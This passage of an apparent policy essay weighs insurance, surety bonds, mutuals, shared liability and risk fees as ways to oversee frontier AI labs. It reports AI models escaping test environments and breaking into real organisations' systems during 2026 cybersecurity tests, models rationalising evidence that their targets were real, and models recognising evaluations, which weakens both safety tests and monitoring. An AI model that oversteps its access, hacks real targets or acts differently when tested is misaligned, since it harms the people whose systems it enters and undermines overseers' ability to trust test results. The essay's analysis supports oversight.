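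Such behaviour makes a good safety result less informative. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, safe models always pass a test, and the test catches 80% of dangerous ones. A model that passes then has a 17% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models learn to recognise the test and it catches only 30% of them, that chance rises to 41%, so the insurer learns little from a pass. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has better access than any insurer, lists this awareness as an important limitation of its own work and accepts that it may make the results less reliable.

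Watching models at work is also becoming harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the research paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

Experts who share the same evidence may still be unsure what it means. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Insurers would start with less expertise and may be overconfident. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five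 said it had mature controls for AI agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the true gap could be smaller than it looks.

### The break-ins of 2026

The $300 million break-in in the earlier example resembles several real events, though the real damage was apparently much smaller. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic started checking its own tests two days later. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during three exercises that were supposed to be simulations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic had left them connected to the internet.

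Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on July 23, identified the three cases the next day, began notifying the organisations on July 27 and told the public on July 30. In September, it disclosed a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed.

An investor holding Anthropic's bonds would have had little warning. System cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, but Anthropic says its checks before release did not reveal a problem this serious. The investor would also have had no reason to ask how Irregular had set up its computers.

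An insurer with the right to audit Anthropic could have asked whether the test environments had internet access. Anthropic would have answered no, because neither it nor Irregular knew about the mistake. Reading records of past tests would probably not have helped either. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, of which six involved a break-in, so an engineer who read 1,000 at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing one. An engineer who checked whether the test machines could reach the internet would have been much more likely to find the fault, provided the insurer's audit rights extended to Irregular.

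OpenAI's case would have been harder to prevent by inspection. Its models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, so the test environment might have passed an inspection the day before. An insurer would have done better to require that a person or program watch the tests as they ran and stop any model that escaped.

A surety's checks would have depended on what it had guaranteed. If it had guaranteed that Anthropic would complete its safety tests, the break-ins might not have counted as a breach, because they happened during those tests. The surety would have had a reason to check the environments only if its bond also covered keeping models contained. Even then, it might have felt safe because of the money Anthropic had in the bank.

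The bond investor would have learned of the first three cases on July 30, with the public, and of the January case about eight months after it happened. Liability policies usually require prompt notice of anything that might lead to a claim, so an insurer might have heard a few days before the public. A surety might have heard later, when someone complained that Anthropic had broken its promise, unless its agreement required earlier notice.

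The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the break-ins, so even their own insurers would not have learned of them from claims. California's law probably didn't require a report either, since Anthropic described no injuries and found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

Outside scrutiny brought the January break-in to light. Anthropic found it while gathering records for METR, which it had asked to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. If an insurer had regularly asked for such records, Anthropic might have found the break-in months earlier, even if the insurer's own staff never spotted anything.

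Once the news was out, a bond investor could only have tried to sell, or asked for a higher return on Anthropic's next bond. An insurer with a suitable contract could have suspended cover for cybersecurity tests until Anthropic showed that the environments were sealed. It could also have required live monitoring and standards for outside partners. But Anthropic had already stopped the tests, and has since adopted similar measures without being prompted by an insurer. A surety that expected to pay a claim could have demanded collateral, but this would have protected the surety without making the tests safer.

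These contracts might not have applied if someone other than the lab was running the test. In August, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. Anthropic's insurer would have had no right to inspect the institute, which is a British government body. The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests anyway, and UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it tightened internet controls and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

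Anthropic's losses from the break-ins would probably have been well below the $20 million deductible in the earlier example, so an insurer would have had to treat them as a warning about larger accidents. It could easily have misread that warning. In July, Anthropic thought the cases were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, after more tests, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. An insurer that renewed the policy in August might have asked only for better-sealed test environments, then learned a month later that the models needed fixing too.

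## Legal designs: mandates, mutuals and shared liability

A rich lab can decline insurance, and an insurer that asks hard questions can lose the lab's business to one that doesn't. Four proposals would use the law to change that. They differ in who would lose money in a disaster, what that party could see inside a lab, and what it could make the lab do.

| Proposal | Who bears the loss | Access to the lab | What it can compel |
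|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory liability insurance | A private insurer, up to the policy limit | Whatever the insurer demands before selling the policy | Precautions, since the lab must have cover |
| A mandate for catastrophes, with a mutual | The labs together, through an insurer they own | Inspections and reviews of accidents | Precautions and common standards |
| Shared residual liability | Rival labs, once the responsible lab runs out of money | Only what labs agree to show each other | Nothing, unless the labs agree to it |
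| Government indemnity | Taxpayers | Answers to a survey | A fee for each training run |

### An insurer in place of a hired inspector

Several American proposals for overseeing labs rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license to check whether labs meet its safety goals. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball have each developed a version, and the non-profit Fathom has turned Ball's into model legislation. Supporters expect IVOs to understand AI better than civil servants do and to update their standards faster than a legislature can amend a law.

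Weil objects that the lab would usually choose and pay its own IVO, which creates the same conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies have. The problem is worse if a certificate also protects the lab from lawsuits, because the lab then has little reason to do more than earn the certificate. A government could revoke the licences of lenient IVOs, but it would need experts to recognise leniency, and the reason for using IVOs was that it lacked those experts.

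Weil would give the job to liability insurers. The law would set a minimum amount of cover for each lab. The insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO or pay an independent firm to do the assessment, and it would lose money if the assessment was wrong. He thinks officials would only have to choose the amount and check that the insurer could pay its claims, without judging which models are safe. But choosing the amount takes some idea of how much harm a lab could do, because a $20 million requirement might make labs less careful and a $500 million one might make them more careful.

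Each policy would last a year and cover the whole company. A large new training run, a decision to let anyone download a model, or abilities beyond those the insurer had examined would trigger a fresh assessment. This deals fairly well with the worry that AI changes too fast for an annual contract, as long as the lab tells the insurer about any such change.

Pricing without a record of losses is a harder problem. Schwarcz and Wolff, writing on the site of the research institute LawAI, argue that insurers are unlikely to model AI risks accurately or to get their customers to take meaningful precautions. Weil answers that an insurer doesn't need the true probability of a disaster, only a price at which it is willing to provide cover. He points out that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a history of satellite losses. To price a lab's risk, they could start from the computing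 power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely customers use the model, and charge extra wherever the evidence was unclear, so a lab that was hard to examine would pay more. Pricing imaginary disasters, as Carpenter (2026) proposes in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, would give insurers some practice.

An insurer can set a price, but if it charges too little, it may not find out for years. It is therefore less clear that competition would keep prices accurate, as Weil expects. Suppose five labs each need $500 million of cover and each has a 2% yearly chance of using all of it. A careful insurer has to charge each lab at least $10 million a year. A careless one charges $6 million, asks no questions and wins all five customers. It has a 60% chance of getting through its first five years without a claim, while collecting $150 million in premiums.

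So lenient insurers could be a problem for Weil's scheme, much as lenient IVOs are for the IVO scheme, though a careless insurer eventually pays. Weil would also require insurers to disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones. The government would still need someone who can read those assessments critically.

Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, and he wants other tools for them, such as letting courts award punitive damages after a near miss. If a break-in did $5 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning into a $100 billion disaster, the court could add $100 million. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that this would work. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Judges and juries would have to guess the odds of disaster,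 and labs might decide that lawyers are a safer investment than safeguards. Near-miss damages also depend on someone suing, and two of the organisations that Claude models broke into in 2026 hadn't noticed the break-ins.

### A large mandate and an insurer that the labs own

Trout also wants compulsory insurance, but thinks a badly designed mandate would achieve almost nothing. He imagines a law that makes many AI companies carry about $100 million of cover against all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for the new customers, keep prices low to gather data, and exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest companies would buy the policies from their own captive insurers.

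His preferred mandate would apply only to the few labs with the most capable models. Each would need $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophes that insurers normally exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. The insurer couldn't be a captive and would need a strong financial rating.

The higher limit gives an insurer more reason to monitor. If an insurer with $2 billion at stake could lower the yearly chance of losing it by half a percentage point, it would save $10 million a year on average, more than enough to pay for a level 3 audit at about $3 million a year. At the rates insurers quoted to Trout for smaller policies, 6% to 10% of the limit, the premium would be $120 million to $200 million a year, less than half of 1% of Anthropic's revenue in mid-2026. But $2 billion would cover only a fiftieth of the cost of a $100 billion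 disaster.

It is also probably more than ordinary insurers would sell, since Trout expects the market to fail somewhat above $500 million. He suggests that the government encourage the labs to form a mutual, which would return unspent premiums to its members and could borrow their engineers. If the labs refused, the government could set up a joint underwriting association, a pool through which insurers have to cover a risk together. The association would cost the labs more, so the threat of one should make a mutual more attractive. Either body would probably be the only seller, so no careless competitor could undercut it.

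Trout regards stopping AI development for lack of available insurance as a "pyrrhic victory". Weil says the system is working if a lab has to slow down because it can't afford its premium. In practice, it may be hard to tell unavailable insurance from unaffordable insurance, because an insurer can refuse a risk by setting an impossibly high price. A legislature would need to decide beforehand what a lab may do while uninsured.

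With Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, Trout has since developed the idea of a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). Their mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Trout, Kvist and Dattani complain that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without experts investigating what went wrong.

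Trout, Dattani and Kvist all work, or have worked, for AIUC, the insurance start-up that wrote a standard for AI agents. The author notes to their opinion piece, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, list Kvist and Dattani as co-founders and Trout as a consultant. Trout later became a research fellow there. AIUC develops the standards, audits and risk models that insurers would need, so a mandate could bring it a lot of business. Kvist used to work at Anthropic, and Dattani is on the board of METR, which a mutual might well hire. Trout says he finished the research for his 2025 paper before he joined AIUC, and that the company didn't fund it.

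### Would rival labs show each other their failures?

Competitors can form a mutual. Many of the largest American law firms insure each other while competing for clients. But a rival learns little of value from hearing that a law firm missed a deadline, whereas an account of how a lab's model escaped might reveal how the lab trains its models or what its next one can do. Nuclear operators had less to lose by being open with each other, because in 1979 most American power companies had a local monopoly.

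The mutual could avoid this by having its own staff inspect each lab and tell the other members only the lab's rating and any lesson they urgently needed. The rivals would then pay for the monitoring without seeing most of the findings. They would have to trust the staff with their secrets, and the staff would be an attractive target for spies.

The mutual's members are outsiders for some decisions but not for others. Suppose five labs share its losses equally and one of them causes a $2 billion disaster. That lab bears $400 million and the other four together bear $1.6 billion, so they have good reason to restrain it. Trout argues that a mutual would be independent enough because no single member could control its board.

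That is a good answer to the worry that one lab would capture the mutual, but it doesn't help when all five labs want the same thing. They might all prefer weak rules on the internal use of unreleased models, for example, because strict rules would slow their research. The people who would suffer from harm above $2 billion have no seat on the board. So a mutual would be independent of each lab, but not of the industry. Independent directors or a regulator's minimum standards would help. A joint underwriting association, which insurers would run, would be more independent, but the labs would probably share less information with it.

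Members might also be too strict with a competitor they wanted to slow down. The McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of US antitrust law but not from claims that they organised a boycott, so Trout says a mutual couldn't exclude a lab arbitrarily. Under a mandate, losing cover could force a lab to stop work, so the lab would need a quick way to appeal.

An insurer can cut its losses by preventing accidents or by lobbying legislators to limit what its customers owe. Trout argues that this lobbying isn't too worrying, because lawyers for injured people also lobby, courts tend to award more when a defendant has insurance, and a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. These points are less reassuring about a mutual, because the labs would be both the insurer and its customers, and could spend their own money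 on lobbying.

The mutual's capital is also a problem. If one flaw caused disasters at all five labs, the mutual could owe $10 billion just as its members were facing lawsuits and losing customers. Reinsurance would bring in money from outside the industry, and the reinsurer would also want to know how the labs were run.

### Making rivals pay for the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a lab causes a disaster and can't pay for all the harm, the other labs should be directly liable for the rest. Friedman, who was a law student when he wrote it, modelled the idea on state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims owed by a bankrupt competitor.

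Under shared liability, if a lab with $20 billion caused $100 billion of harm, it would pay out everything it had, and its rivals would owe the other $80 billion in proportion to how risky each one is. A rival with a 40% share would owe $32 billion. If the chance of such a disaster were 1 in 1,000 each year, halving that chance would be worth $16 million a year to that rival, but only $1 million a year to an insurer with a $2 billion limit. Of the private arrangements, shared liability gives somebody by far the strongest reason to care about extreme harm.

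Shared liability doesn't give labs the right to inspect one another, though. Friedman expects them to negotiate agreements on safety practices and outside audits, share tools for controlling their models, and perhaps form mutuals that offer more cover to members with better safeguards. He would exempt this cooperation from antitrust law. But a lab that needed nothing from its rivals could refuse to take part, and they would still share its liability.

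Friedman's way of dividing the bill is also rather crude. He suggests estimating each lab's riskiness from its computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly measure how big the lab is. Spending $50 million on better containment would therefore not reduce a lab's share, though losing customers would.

Friedman would make the responsible lab exhaust its own money before its rivals pay anything. This is his main defence against the objection that shared liability would encourage labs to take more risks. The responsible lab would have exactly as much to lose as it does today, so its own incentive to be careful would not change, and any improvement would have to come from pressure by the other labs. He argues that fear of a reckless competitor would make them press harder.

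Bankrupting the responsible lab could also backfire if its staff were the people best able to prevent a repeat, or if a less scrupulous company bought its models. Friedman therefore considers making the rivals pay once damages pass a fixed sum and treating their payments as a loan the lab must repay, which would make the rivals something like the lab's sureties.

Perhaps the biggest doubt is whether the rivals could pay. A $100 billion AI disaster would probably lower every lab's value, and a $32 billion bill might bankrupt a second lab and pass its share on to the other three. The nuclear industry avoids this by capping what each reactor's owner can owe, but a low cap would remove most of the incentive that makes Friedman's design interesting. The scheme also depends on ordinary liability law, since rivals have little to fear if courts rarely hold labs responsible, as he acknowledges.

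### A fee before the disaster

Some disasters would be so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, and the worst might leave no courts to enforce payment. In 2024, before he proposed a mutual, Trout suggested charging labs in advance. The government would promise to cover the harm, and any lab training a model above a certain size would be required to pay a fee for the training run. If officials valued a disaster at $100 billion and the run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing it, the fee would be $100 million. Halving the risk would save the lab $50 million, which equals the full benefit to society and is more than an insurer with a capped policy could offer.

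The government has tried something similar with nuclear plants, but it set each plant's fee for coverage by multiplying the plant's maximum power by a fixed number, so operators couldn't lower their fees by being careful. Trout wants fees based on risk, and he would get the probabilities from a regular survey of experts, including people at the labs.

To encourage honest answers, he would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people for giving answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 30% of experts say the chance of disaster is above 1 in 1,000, but respondents had predicted that only 15% would say so. The method scores each answer by

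ln(actual share / predicted share)

so the worried experts get ln(0.30 / 0.15), or about 0.69. The others get ln(0.70 / 0.85), or about −0.19. The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who is worried expects more worried colleagues than an unworried person does, and so expects the average prediction to be too low. Giving the true opinion is then the best way to earn the bonus, provided that most other people are honest.

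A lab would still have an incentive to understate its own risk. Trout would either pay labs enough for honest answers to outweigh that incentive or leave out a lab's answers when calculating its own fee. Labs could also agree to give low estimates of each other's risk, so he proposes heavy fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers and a large majority of independent experts. He adds that each lab would be tempted to break such an agreement, because giving high estimates of its competitors' risk raises their fees. This temptation makes collusion less likely but could also push the estimates too high.

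Leaving out the lab's answers would exclude the people who know most about its models. The independent experts would rely mainly on what the lab had published, and even METR's researchers, who had far better access, were very uncertain about what they saw. The method rewards experts for giving sincere opinions, but they can all sincerely make the same mistake, and nobody could correct them by comparing a 1 in 1,000 estimate with what happened. Still, a lab could lower its fee by showing the experts good evidence that it was safe, much as it could under an assurance bond.

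Trout would spend the fees on safety research that the labs help to choose. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions to it. If four labs gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If one lab alone gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula favours research that several labs find useful, which each would rather leave the others to fund. A lab could also draw more government money by disguising one contribution as several, so the scheme would need fraud checks.

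Under this design, no monitor would have its own money at stake. Taxpayers would bear the loss, and the experts who set the fees would lose nothing if they were wrong. Trout himself says the design is closer to a tax on danger.

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would combine public and private money in three layers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool, and government-backed reinsurance for extreme events. His pool would handle frequent, smaller losses, whereas Trout wants the mutual to focus on catastrophes. Smaller losses are easier to share and price, but Trout's review found that insurers did least to prevent harm from them.

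### Would governments stop building their own expertise?

Critics of private oversight also fear that governments will come to depend on it and never hire the people they need. Trout finds this fear reasonable, but replies that private regulators often work better when the government might step in, and that insurers sometimes test a safety measure that later becomes law. American car insurers, for instance, lobbied for compulsory airbags.

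The nuclear industry had a strong public regulator as well as insurers, but AI labs have no such regulator. All four designs would give officials difficult technical work, such as setting the amount of cover, deciding whether a mutual's standards were too weak, or estimating the damage from a disaster. Weil also wants direct public oversight of the extreme risks that premiums don't reflect. A government without its own experts would struggle to do any of this, but a legislature that passed an insurance mandate might well feel that it had dealt with the problem.

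### The law in December 2026

None of the main American measures on AI safety would make labs carry insurance or post a bond, judging by their published summaries. Most would rely on audits, disclosure or lawsuits.

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed federal bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that members of both parties introduced it on July 23. It would require risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits, with heavier duties for larger developers. The largest would have to hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would report to federal overseers. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

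The bill may not get far in its present form. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

The FRONTIER Act came out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). That draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). States regulate most insurance and might be the first to require labs to carry it, but a federal law that blocked state rules on AI could stop them from doing so, depending on its wording.

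States have mostly considered IVOs. California's SB 813 would have protected labs from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general, but it failed in 2026. Connecticut passed a law creating a multi-year pilot. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without making it immune. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

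The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make labs strictly liable for catastrophes, including events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500 or destroy $1 billion of property. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, and a lab couldn't avoid liability by arguing that its model had acted on its own. If several developers had worked on the model, victims could recover full damages from any one of them. Friedman's plan goes further and would also charge labs that had nothing to do with the catastrophe.

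Strict liability would make it easier for an insurer to predict when it would have to pay. But the institute's summary doesn't mention compulsory insurance, and a lab can't pay more than it has, even if it is clearly liable for more.

The Trump administration also favours liability, though under existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think liability would work better than new rules. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new federal task force warned labs to report incidents at once and repair the harm or face unspecified consequences. Legal experts told Eastland that current law may be too weak for this approach. Few precedents settle how careful a lab has to be, or when the customer using the model is to blame. A lab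 that doubts it would ever have to pay has little reason to buy insurance.

In June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control, or automate AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic followed in October with a draft bill of its own, described in Ghaffary's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). It would require labs to publish test results and admit independent evaluators, and would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. In November, Amodei set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). With the power to block models, the government could stop a dangerous release directly,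 which an insurer cannot do if the lab is free to operate without insurance.

Weil thinks Congress could add compulsory insurance to the FRONTIER Act with a single amendment, since the bill already provides for licensed verifiers, federal oversight and audits of the largest labs. The amendment would have to specify how much cover a lab needs, whether a captive (an insurer the lab owns) can provide it, and who must sell it if ordinary insurers refuse. If Trout is right, a mandate that got those details wrong would do little good.
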